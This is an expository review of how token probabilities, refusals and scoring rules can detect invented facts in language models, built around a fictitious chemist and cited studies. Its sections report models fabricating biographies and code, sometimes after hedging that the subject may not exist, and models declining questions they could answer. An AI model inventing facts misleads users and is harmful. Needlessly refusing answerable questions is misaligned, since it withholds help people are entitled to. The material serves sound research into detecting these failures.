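The AUROC of 0.8 comes from pooling all responses. When Snel and Oh computed it within single responses, the average trend was the same, but the first-token AUROC varied heavily between responses, so the drop may not appear in a given answer.

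The 0.8 figure may also overstate how well the method works, because the unmarked tokens include every comma and "the", which are easy to tell from the start of an invented detail. A harder test would compare invented details with the first tokens of true ones, such as "pioneering" in the answer about Curie. Snel and Oh checked that the pattern was absent at matching positions near the start of clean responses, but details do not necessarily begin at those positions. Some of the measured difference may arise because many tokens are plausible wherever a new detail could start, whether it is true or invented.

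The data also come from a different kind of task than the Varrowby case. A model summarising an article makes errors by departing from the facts in its prompt, but a question about Varrowby supplies no such facts. The four models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. Snel and Oh add that they pooled all types of error and that the annotations involve subjective judgement.

Because the signal sits at one end of a detail, it makes sense to score the detail as a unit. *HalluEntity* (2025) does this for named entities by combining the scores of their tokens. Focus, one of the five methods it compares, adjusts log-probabilities and entropy for "hallucination propagation", in which tokens that build on an invented one look reliable. Across 17 models, methods that took account of context did better than those that used each token's probability separately, though *HalluEntity* still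 calls the context-aware methods suboptimal.

### Models trained only on made-up people

The closest thing to a controlled test of Premise 2 comes from models trained only on text the researchers wrote. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on synthetic biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace drawn from 800 cities and an employer drawn from 500 companies. The standard model had 44 million parameters and was trained on biographies of 64,000 people. The team then gave it biographies of 16,000 new people. Both sets of biographies used the same kinds of sentences, so they differed only in whether the person had appeared in the training text.

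An ideal model with no information about a person would give each possible answer a probability equal to how common that answer is. With 800 equally likely cities, each would get a log-probability of −6.68. Zucchet and colleagues used this as their no-information baseline. If the trained model matched it on unseen people, it would be spreading its probability exactly as widely as its lack of information warranted.

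As soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training text, it also began to put too much probability on wrong answers about everyone else. This lowers the average log-probability of the true answer. Suppose, for example, that a model gives 0.5 to one city at random and divides the rest equally among the other 799. The true city then gets a log-probability of −0.69 in one case out of 800 and −7.38 in the others. The average is about −7.37, which is worse than the −6.68 of a model that gives all 800 cities equal probability.

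Still, the model's top candidate had a lower probability and its distributions had higher entropy for unseen people than for known ones, and the researchers conclude that such inventions are detectable "to some extent". So Premise 2 is right that ignorance spreads the probability, but the spread is smaller than the premise claims and smaller than it should be.

The likely reason is how models store facts. Earlier work suggests that the first layers combine the tokens of a name and later layers use the result to look up facts stored under that name. An unseen name has no entry of its own but may resemble several names that do. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing facts about more people in the same model would bring the entries closer together and make the problem worse, though they did not test this. Their setup probably encourages such mix-ups, because all names came from the same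 lists. With 1,000 surnames, an unseen person shared a surname with about 64 people in the training text, whereas "Varrowby" has no such matches. The models were also very small and had no way to decline to answer.

### What makes an invented detail probable

A model can infer something about a person from a name it has never seen. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash guess the racial category of American voters. To rule out memorised records, the study shuffled first names and surnames within each category, producing full names that belonged to no voter in its files. On samples of 2,000 voters each from North Carolina and Florida, the model was at least as accurate with the shuffled names as with the real ones. A few of the shuffled names may occur elsewhere in its training text, but the model probably relied mostly on the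 first name and surname separately.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, show the same pattern in statements of fact. They put generated names into sentences such as "[name] was born in" and kept the completions that GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models repeated across paraphrases. A Korean-sounding name, such as Kye Ji-Su, leads a model to predict South Korean citizenship. For each model, they traced more than 8,000 repeated completions to surface cues of this kind. Such cues can also affect completions about real people. Of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly in an earlier study, it probably relied on such cues for 510.

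The name "Varrowby" sounds northern English, since many place names in that region end in "-by". That could be why "Leeds" has a log-probability of −2.81 in the example, whereas a uniform guess over 800 world cities would give −6.68. A nationality would be even more probable, and a model might give "English" a probability of 0.9, but it would be as invented as the birth year.

Stock phrases have a similar effect, whatever the name. Saynova and colleagues give the example "Adam Doe was born in", which can lead to "London" because "born in" and "London" often occur together. Invented references may be an extreme case. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026), made-up citations have lower entropy than real ones, because a model can fluently fill in the pattern of author and year, while recalling a real reference involves rare details.

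Saynova and colleagues measured consistency rather than probability. They counted a completion as confident if it was among the top three candidates for at least five paraphrases. "London" could meet that criterion with a probability of 0.05 each time. They also selected clear examples of each behaviour, so their counts don't show how often models rely on cues.

The test fails if the model has learned about a real person with the same name. If the invented chemist were called Edmund Barlow, the model might produce facts about a real Edmund Barlow with high probabilities. A near match can be enough. Jung and Gonen found that models sometimes replace a made-up term with a similar real one without flagging the change, as when a question about "deathinducing excitation" gets an explanation of the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins. Some errors in the biographies of Monperrus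 look similar. One model's biography credited him with a tool that his former students had built, and several dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. These errors are close to the truth, so the models may not have spread their probability very widely.

The last influence on a token's probability is the text the model has already written. After "born in Leeds", a model could give "Yorkshire" a probability of 0.95, because Leeds is in Yorkshire. After "1823", it would be nearly certain to call Varrowby a nineteenth-century chemist. Both claims are invented, but they are probable because each follows from an earlier, improbable invention. If the answer had opened with "an English chemist from Yorkshire", there would have been far fewer plausible alternatives to "Leeds". Later details in a long invented biography therefore have more earlier text to follow from, although an arbitrary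 detail such as a day of birth stays improbable wherever it appears.

### How models respond to things that don't exist

How much this matters depends on how often models invent things, which Jung and Gonen measured. Their benchmark contains 62,411 nonexistent concepts built from pieces of real ones. For technical terms, they swapped in other words or blends of words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For named things such as festivals, elections and conferences, they joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human". The set contains no people, and they removed people from the one source organised around named subjects.

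They asked 23 models whether a concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. They counted any response that didn't decline as a hallucination, since there is nothing true to report. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

The table gives the percentage of questions about named things that selected models answered as if the thing were real.

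| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 31 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4 | 58 | 38 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |

Most models did better when asked whether something existed than when the question assumed it did. The user's question about "the chemist Edmund Varrowby" assumes he existed, which makes it the riskier kind. Larger models did not reliably invent less, as the larger Qwen model invented more than the smaller one. Specialized training did not reliably help either. A medical version of Gemma invented facts about half as often as the general model, but the rate rose from 64% in the general Mistral model to 90% in a legal version.

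Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model declined to answer, and 11 of them still contained false or invented claims about something related. They also note that commercial assistants often search the web before answering and decline when they find nothing, so rates of invention may be lower for those products.

An improbable token is better evidence of invention in a model that often invents. On questions about dates, about one in 75 of Llama 3.1's answers would be invented, compared with more than three in four of Gemma 3's. The same probability threshold would be far more useful on Gemma 3's answers, at least in ordinary use where real and nonexistent subjects are mixed.

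The benchmark also addresses the concern that few users ask about fictitious people. Jung and Gonen compared made-up concepts with real ones that were either rare (at most 15 occurrences in the document collection) or common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate of declining to answer about made-up concepts correlated at 0.777 with the rate for rare ones, but only at 0.306 with the rate for common ones. A general tendency to decline can't fully explain this result, since it would have raised both correlations.

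Models also declined in similar ways for nonexistent and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted these responses into types, such as admitting uncertainty, asking for context or suggesting a different term. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix of types and 1 means no overlap, the median difference was 0.09 between nonexistent and rare concepts and about 0.43 between nonexistent and common ones. A model may therefore be about as likely to answer a question about a real but forgotten chemist as one about Varrowby. Jung and Gonen scored only the text of the responses, so whether the token probabilities also match is an open question.

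### Real person, fictitious person and refusal

The most direct test of the argument would compare token log-probabilities for a real person, a fictitious person and a refusal, using the same question each time. No such experiment seems to have been published, though someone may have reported an informal attempt in a forum post. Zucchet and colleagues closely matched known and unknown people but did not include refusals.

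Mason and Anand come nearest to covering known facts, invented facts and refusals together. They asked four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included 25 about fictional people or papers, 25 about invented historical events and 25 about fabricated citations. Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length. On five further models, including DeepSeek-V3, entropy computed from only the five most probable tokens at each position gave AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88.

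The questions weren't matched, however. A question about the capital of France differs from one about an imaginary scientist in much more than whether the model knows the answer. The 0.757 score also compares types of question, so refusals and inventions both count as responses to unanswerable questions. Mason and Anand write that refusals have low entropy and look like confident correct answers, but they don't score refusals separately. They also contradict themselves about inventions. They treat low entropy in made-up citations as an exception, which implies that inventions usually have high entropy, but elsewhere they write that models often fabricate with low entropy.

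A matched test would need pairs of real and fictitious people whose names are equally rare and split into the same number of tokens. It would also need a way to handle refusals, which have no position where a birthplace would appear. The test could supply the words "Edmund Varrowby was born in", even on runs where the model had declined, and record the model's probability distribution for the next token.

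## Token probabilities in refusals

On some runs, the model in the worked example declines to answer the question about Edmund Varrowby, saying "I am not aware of any chemist called Edmund Varrowby." The sentence gives no birthplace or year, so it cannot contain an improbable one. The probabilities below are illustrative, as before.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.60 | −0.51 |
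| "am" | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| "not" | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| "aware" | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| "of" | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| "any" | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| "chemist" | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| "called" | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| "Edmund" | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| "Varrowby" | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The least probable word in the refusal is "called", at 0.35, because "named" would also have fit. In the true answer about Marie Curie, "pioneering" has a probability of 0.08. A detector that flags tokens below 0.1 would therefore flag the true answer but not the refusal, which also has the higher average log-probability over the tokens shown. The refusal's tokens are probable because assistants decline in a few set phrases, and because its one rare word, the surname, is repeated from the question. The refusal does make a claim, since removing "not" would reverse its meaning, but the claim is about what information the model has, so its high probability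 is not evidence about any chemist.

Refusals can have higher token probabilities than answers, but they don't always. Few studies have measured this, and one that did found mixed results. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on two sets of about 1,000 general-knowledge questions each. The model rarely declined by itself, but when the researchers started its answer with "It must be" or "Undoubtedly it is", it sometimes finished the sentence with a refusal, such as "It must be impossible to answer this question without more information." On one set, the average log-probability per token was 0.18 to 0.21 higher for these refusals than for the model's original answers to the same questions, which makes each token about a fifth more probable. On the other set it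 was 0.09 to 0.10 lower, a smaller drop than the 0.18 or so that the added phrases generally caused on that set.

### Declining, wording and ignorance

When a model declines, three probabilities are easy to confuse:

- The probability of declining is how often the model would decline this question, in any words.
- The probability of the wording is how often it would use this particular sentence, given that it declines.
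- The probability of ignorance is how likely it is that the model knows no answer, given that it declined.

The token probabilities in the table combine declining and wording:

P(this sentence) = P(model declines) × P(this sentence | model declines)

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.046 for the whole sentence. If the model declines on 64% of runs, the probability that it uses this wording when it declines is 0.046 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.07. The sentence is improbable even though declining is likely, because there are many ways to decline. After "I am not", for example, the model could have written "familiar with" instead of "aware of". The 0.45 for "aware" mostly reflects uncertainty about wording, as does the 0.08 for "pioneering".

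The equation has no term for the probability that the model doesn't know the answer. A model might decline to answer on 99% of runs because it has never encountered a name, or because its developers trained it not to discuss private people. Telling these cases apart takes other evidence, such as whether the model answers correctly when someone insists on an answer.

### The choice between declining and answering

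The most informative token in the Varrowby refusal is probably the first. There the model gives "I" a probability of 0.60 and "Edmund" 0.35, so the main alternative to a refusal was a biography. The log-probability of "I" alone, −0.51, doesn't show this, since it would be the same if the rest of the probability had gone to "Unfortunately" and "Sorry". A reader also needs the probabilities of the alternatives, and some companies' software returns these for the few most probable tokens at each position.

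The probabilities of alternative first tokens are also useful when the model answers. If it writes "Edmund Varrowby was a chemist", the 0.60 probability of "I" suggests that it would more often have declined. In the answer about Curie, "Marie" has a probability of 0.95, which leaves at most 0.05 for all refusals combined. Unlike the low probability of "pioneering", a high probability of declining can't come from a choice between two good adjectives.

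To estimate the probability of declining, it isn't enough to read off the probability of "I". Other openings can lead to a refusal, "I" can lead to an answer ("I believe Edmund Varrowby was born in Leeds"), and "Edmund" can lead to a refusal ("Edmund Varrowby does not appear in any source I know"). Each opening therefore has to be weighted by how often it ends in a refusal. With made-up figures:

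| Opening | Probability | Share of continuations that decline | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 |
| "Edmund" | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| "There" | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.64, ignoring the last 0.01 of probability. Anyone starting from log-probabilities must convert them to probabilities before calculating this sum.

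The first token's probabilities don't give the values in the third column. The only general way to get them is to let the model continue, and at that point it is simpler to sample whole responses and count the refusals. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask each question 100 times and record the share of refusals. If the true share is 0.64, the share measured from 100 runs will usually fall between 0.54 and 0.74. This method requires 100 responses per question, whereas a single response is enough to get the opening probabilities.

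### What makes a model decline

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the choice between refusing and answering can depend on the chat format. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it can't find a sports figure with that name. Without the chat format, it continues the text, and completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

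Two groups of features inside the model affect the first token of its reply. (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept.) Features for sport make the name of a sport more likely, while "can't answer" features make "I", the first word of the apology, more likely. The "can't answer" features are active by default whenever the model replies to a user, so it declines unless other features suppress them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates known-name features, which suppress them, and the model replies "Basketball".

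Strengthening the known-name features in the Batkin question makes the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produces replies such as "Hypothetical". This account is incomplete, though. Activating the unfamiliar-name features is not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions have to be strong compared with the features' normal activity.

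The known-name features respond to the name, whether or not the model knows the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku names a famous one that he didn't write. His name weakly activates the known-name features, which is enough to suppress the refusal, and the model makes a plausible guess. Weakening those features enough makes it decline. The mechanism handles Varrowby easily because his name is entirely unfamiliar, but when a name is half-familiar, the model may begin an answer without knowing the fact.

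Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for components that were active for one group of names and not the other, and the best ones separated the two groups in all four subjects. One is active for *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

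The team tested whether these components affect refusals, using 100 questions about unknown names. In the smaller Gemma model, strengthening the unknown-name component raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every subject, and removing it from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name component reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. Ferrando and colleagues had found the components in the base model, so post-training probably attached refusals to a signal that already existed.

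The reason stated in a refusal can also be a set phrase. When the researchers asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, Gemma replied that it had no access to real-time information. When they strengthened the unknown-name component, it gave nearly the same reason for not saying where LeBron James was born. Birthplaces don't change, so that question doesn't require real-time access, and the researchers' intervention was the actual cause of the refusal.

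### Familiarity as a matter of degree

A name can also be more or less familiar. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models on 1,440 names of Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities: 1,200 real ones, spread evenly across ten levels of Wikipedia readership, and 240 invented ones that split into about as many tokens as the real ones. For each model, he trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything.

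The table gives the AUROC for separating real from invented names in the largest model of each family. Bielik and PLLuM are trained for Polish, Gemma is from Google, and Qwen is from Alibaba.

| Model | Probe | First-token entropy | Refusals in 1,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.56 | 779 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0 |

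The probe did far better than first-token entropy. Some of its success may come from spelling, though, because a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. In Bielik, the probe's score also rose with readership (rank correlation 0.57), but in Gemma and Qwen the correlation was only about 0.1.

These results limit what can be concluded from the first token. Three of the models never declined, so their first tokens involved no choice between declining and answering, whatever information about the name they held internally. Gemma did decline, but entropy doesn't show which option was more likely. If "I", which opens a refusal, has a probability of 0.95 and "Edmund", which opens an answer, has 0.05, the entropy is 0.20. Swapping the probabilities gives the same entropy, so a model that is nearly sure to decline can't be distinguished from one that is nearly sure to answer. The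 summed probability of refusal openings would distinguish them, but Brzezinka did not test it.

He also showed that familiarity can determine whether Gemma refuses. Using 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, he found a direction in the model's activations that separated the well-known names from the rest, then shifted the activations along that direction while the model wrote. Shifting towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting towards "familiar" lowered refusals on the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead. Equally large shifts in random directions garbled the text and never caused a refusal. He tested the effect on the same athletes he had used to find the direction, so it may be somewhat smaller on new names.

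Refusals depend on the type of subject as well as its familiarity. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes the gap to a policy of caution about biographies. If he is right, a high probability of declining is weaker evidence of ignorance when the question is about a person.

### Refusals from policy

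Copyright refusals are the clearest example of refusals that may not reflect ignorance. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models judge their own confidence, using 200 multiple-choice questions. Fifty required recalling a specific word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* novel. These fifty questions led to most of the refusals, and most of those were about copyright. Such a refusal would read the same whether or not the model had memorised the chapter.

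Privacy refusals have the same problem, because a model may decline to give a private person's home address whether or not the address was in its training text. The opening tokens don't show whether the model lacks the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku also tends to begin with "I apologize" when it declines a harmful request, such as writing an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It declines that request because it has learned that mixing them produces a toxic gas. The probability of "I" may be equally high in that reply and in the one about Michael Batkin.

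### Refusals of questions the model can answer

Models also decline factual questions that they could have answered. To measure this, Pan and colleagues first let the model return "UNANSWERED", then repeat the questions it declined and instruct it to always answer. If the forced answer is right, the refusal was unnecessary, though a few right answers may be lucky guesses.

From the two rounds they compute a Refusal Index, defined as the rank correlation between a question's probability of refusal and its probability of error. A model that always declines its harder questions first would score 1, and one that declines at random would score 0. Two rounds don't reveal these probabilities directly, so the researchers assume that each question has a hidden refusal tendency and a hidden difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the refusal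 tendency passes one threshold, and is wrong when the difficulty passes another. The overall refusal and error rates fix the thresholds. The researchers then choose the ρ that best fits the number of questions that were both declined and wrong, and convert it to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6 ÷ π) × arcsin(ρ ÷ 2)

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions, and would get 50 wrong if it had to answer them all. If 25 of the declined questions are among those it would get wrong, as expected by chance, the index is 0. If 30 are, the index is about 0.30, and if 40 are, it is about 0.80.

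On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open models had indexes between 0.36 and 0.54, so their refusals tracked ignorance only loosely. Across the 16 models tested on short factual questions, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and Anthropic's models scored highest. Instructing models to be more cautious made them decline more often but hardly changed the index, so a refusal did not become a much better sign of ignorance. Pan and colleagues warn that the index isn't suited to safety refusals, where the model may decline because it knows the answer.

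### Answers that hedge and then invent

Some responses begin like refusals and then invent facts. A model might write, "I am not aware of any chemist called Edmund Varrowby, but he was probably born in Leeds." Up to the surname, this response has the same tokens and probabilities as the plain refusal. A program that classifies responses by their opening words would count it as a refusal and never check "Leeds". Jung and Gonen found false or invented claims in 11 of the 64 refusals they read, which suggests that such mixtures are fairly common.

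The best figures come from programming. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 requests that no code could satisfy, for example because they named a software package that doesn't exist. The models produced code with no basis in reality on 54% of these requests and declined 31%. In 19% of the failures, the model first warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway, which the researchers count as hallucination. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels on the type of failure in only 67% of cases, so the 19% is approximate.

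Hedging made up 4% of failures in the two oldest models and 29% in the three that failed least often. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a suspect request before they learn to decline it. If so, an opening such as "I am not aware" may be a less reliable sign of a refusal in a model partway through that process. The models wrongly declined only one of 1,547 matched requests that code could satisfy, so they were not simply cautious in general.

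### How studies count refusals

Researchers evaluating a detector have to decide how to handle refusals, and that decision can affect the result more than the detector does. Suppose a model gives 100 true answers, 100 invented answers and 100 refusals, and a score based on token probabilities ranks an invented answer as more suspect than a true one 75% of the time. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that the score ranks every refusal as less suspect than every answer.

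| Treatment of refusals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.75 |
| Count them as true answers | 0.88 |
| Count them as false answers | 0.38 |

If refusals count as true, half of all false–true pairs consist of an invention and a refusal, which the score always orders correctly. If refusals count as false, half the pairs consist of a refusal and a true answer, which the score always orders incorrectly. In both cases, the score correctly orders 75% of the pairs that consist of an invention and a true answer.

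Mason and Anand's AUROC of 0.757 is probably somewhat distorted in this way, because it counts refusals together with inventions. If refusals do have low entropy, the AUROC for inventions alone could be higher.

The effect reverses when a score rates refusals as highly suspect, as happened with Gemma in Brzezinka's study. He used the familiarity probe to predict which answers about real names were wrong, but the AI judge grading them marked most refusals as correct. Because Gemma refused mainly on unfamiliar names, unfamiliarity seemed to go with correct answers, and the probe's AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing. Counting refusals as correct also made Gemma look more accurate, with an error rate of 60% instead of the 90% it had on the 149 names it answered. Only 13 of those names had mostly correct answers, too few to show how good the probe was.

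Studies also differ in how they recognise a refusal. The table includes *HALOGEN* (2025), a benchmark by Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues with 10,923 prompts, some that a model should answer and some that it should decline.

| Study | How it recognises a refusal | How it counts one |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Matches set phrases | Leaves it out when comparing right and wrong answers |
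| Pan and colleagues | Looks for "UNANSWERED", then asks an AI grader | As a separate class, and asks again |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Finds no readable choice from A to D | As a random choice with 25% confidence |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Uses a refusal classifier or task-specific checks | As a success if the model should decline, otherwise as a failure to respond |
| Dasu and colleagues | Uses an AI judge that knows why the request is impossible | As a success, unless the model also writes the code |

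All of these methods make errors. One *HALOGEN* task uses questions about famous meetings between people whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The AI judge's labels for this task matched human labels on 83 of 100 sampled responses. Dasu and colleagues found that their judge often classed an empty response as a refusal when the model had run out of space while reasoning, so they added a rule to catch these cases.

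Excluding refusals keeps them from distorting the AUROC, but it favours models that refuse the hard questions, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues reject this approach. They instead treat every refusal as a blind guess among four options. This is reasonable when a model lacks the answer, but it misrepresents a model that refuses because of copyright.

Ravichander and colleagues instead report how often a model responds and what share of its claims are false when it does. When asked for biographies, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model responded to 65% of requests, and 34% of its claims were false. The 13-billion-parameter model responded to every request, and 51% of its claims were false. The smaller model still scores higher, 0.49 to 0.43, on a combined measure that gives no credit for declining a biography.

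## Scoring a whole answer, and how well the scores work

A model returns a probability for every token, so a detector needs a rule that combines them into a single score for the whole answer. The choice of rule matters a great deal. On one set of questions, two rules applied to the same answers from the same model had AUROCs of 0.32 and 0.83.

### The mean and the minimum

The most common score is the mean log-probability of the answer's T tokens:

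mean log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T

Dividing by T stops long sentences from scoring badly just for being long. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of minus the mean log-probability. A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity and mean log-probability rank answers identically, so they have the same AUROC.

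The other simple score is the probability of the least probable token, min(p₁, …, p_T). The table shows both scores for each answer in the worked example, calculated from the four tokens listed for that answer. The last column uses only the birthplace and the year.

| Answer | Mean log-probability | Perplexity | Least probable token | Least probable of birthplace and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact (Curie) | −0.65 | 1.9 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
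| Invented fact (Varrowby) | −1.93 | 6.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Refusal (Varrowby) | −0.34 | 1.4 | 0.45 | undefined |

The mean ranks the refusal as the most confident of the three answers, although the refusal gives no fact about Varrowby. The plain minimum hardly separates the true answer from the invented one, because "pioneering" is nearly as improbable as "1823". Restricting the minimum to the birthplace and year separates them widely, but someone has to pick those tokens. A program that looked for fact-bearing tokens might well include "pioneering", since replacing it with "minor" would change the claim. The refusal has no score under the restricted minimum because it contains neither a birthplace nor a year.

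The mean also hides short inventions in long answers. It rises from −1.93 to −1.06 when taken over all 15 tokens of the longer Varrowby answer, because tokens such as "College" are easy to predict. If the model added another 85 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.20, the mean would be −0.33, about the same as the refusal's, even though the answer would still contain the invented town, year and college.

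The minimum has the opposite problem. Suppose one token in a hundred has a probability below 0.05 only because of wording. A sound answer of 20 tokens then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such token, and one of 200 tokens has an 87% chance. A fixed cut-off on the minimum will therefore flag most long answers.

### Scoring part of the answer

Two recent scores try to avoid both problems by looking at a small part of the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy H:

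first-token confidence = 1 − H ÷ ln 100

The result is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Two equally likely towns would give 0.85, and 25 equally likely towns would give 0.30.

First-token entropy works best when the answer is just a name. If a user asks where Varrowby was born and the model replies "Leeds", the first token is the invented fact. If it replies "Edmund Varrowby was born in Leeds", the first token comes from the question, and its entropy mostly reflects the choice between answering and declining. The score also ignores everything after the first token, so it would miss a wrong day after a correct month.

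Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, instead search the whole answer for its least confident pair of neighbouring words. They average the token probabilities within each word, then average each word with the next:

word confidence q = mean probability of the word's tokens

lowest span confidence = the smallest value of (q₁ + q₂) ÷ 2 over all pairs of adjacent words

In the longer Varrowby answer, the lowest-scoring pair is "1823" and "He", with a confidence of (0.03 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.34. Averaging two words keeps one improbable word from deciding the score alone, but it also makes invented facts harder to detect. If the words on either side of an invented year each have a probability of 0.99, no pair that includes the year can score below 0.495, however improbable the year is. The score also doesn't distinguish unusual wording from invented facts. If the words next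 to "pioneering" each had a probability of 0.60, the true answer about Curie would also score 0.34.

### Average entropy

The scores so far, apart from first-token confidence, use only the probability of the token that the model wrote. Moslonka and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, use the alternatives at every position. They compute the entropy over the K most probable candidates and average it over the answer:

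entropy production rate = (1 ÷ T) × Σ over positions [ −Σ over top K candidates p log₂ p ]

They use base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits. Multiplying by 0.69 converts it to natural logarithms.

The cut-off at K makes the score usable with commercial models, whose software returns only a few candidates. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, all candidates outside the top ten usually had a combined probability below 0.0001. Detection stopped improving once K reached about 8 to 10.

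Like the mean log-probability, this average hides one uncertain spot in a long answer. It also ignores which token the software picked, so it barely reflects the error when the software picks a wrong year with a probability of 0.02 over the right year at 0.98. The minimum log-probability would easily reveal this error. Moslonka and colleagues add that the score raises false alarms over style and sentence structure, mostly near the start of an answer.

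### Classifiers trained on the probabilities

A fixed formula gives every answer the same treatment, whereas a classifier can learn from examples which patterns go with errors. The trained version of the entropy production rate is one of the simplest. For each rank k, from the most probable candidate to the fifteenth, it computes the term s = −p log₂ p at every position. It then takes the average and the maximum of that term over the answer:

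score = β₀ + Σ βₖ × (average of sₖ) + Σ γₖ × (maximum of sₖ)

With 15 ranks, the score has 31 weights. Moslonka and colleagues fit them by logistic regression on answers labelled right or wrong. Including the maximum lets one uncertain spot affect the score even when uncertainty is low in the rest of the answer.

*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) presents LOS-Net, which uses much more information. At each position, it receives the 1,000 largest probabilities in order, the probability of the token the language model wrote, and that token's rank. The rank matters because a token with a probability of 0.1 may be the model's first choice if the distribution is flat, or its second choice if another token has 0.9. A transformer with about a million parameters (the same type of network as a language model, but thousands of times smaller) processes the whole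 sequence and outputs one score.

The team proves that LOS-Net can approximate the mean, minimum and maximum scores as closely as desired, so replacing those scores with LOS-Net loses nothing in principle, given enough training examples. In their experiments, LOS-Net beat every method they compared it with, and versions without the full distributions did substantially worse. It takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per answer.

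Any such classifier needs labelled answers, and it may learn patterns that hold only for one model or one type of question.

### Two methods for comparison

Two other families of detectors show how much information token probabilities leave out. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, has the model answer the same question several times. A natural language inference model groups the answers by meaning, and the score is the entropy over the groups:

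semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) ln P(meaning)

Suppose a model is asked ten times where Varrowby was born, and it answers Leeds three times, York twice, Durham twice and three other towns once each. Estimating the probabilities from these counts gives a semantic entropy of 1.70. If it answers Warsaw all ten times for Curie, the semantic entropy is 0, even if each answer is worded differently. Grouping answers by meaning removes most of the uncertainty about wording, but it takes longer. For 100 questions, Qiao and colleagues needed 11 seconds to generate one answer per question, and 56 seconds to generate seven per question and compare them.

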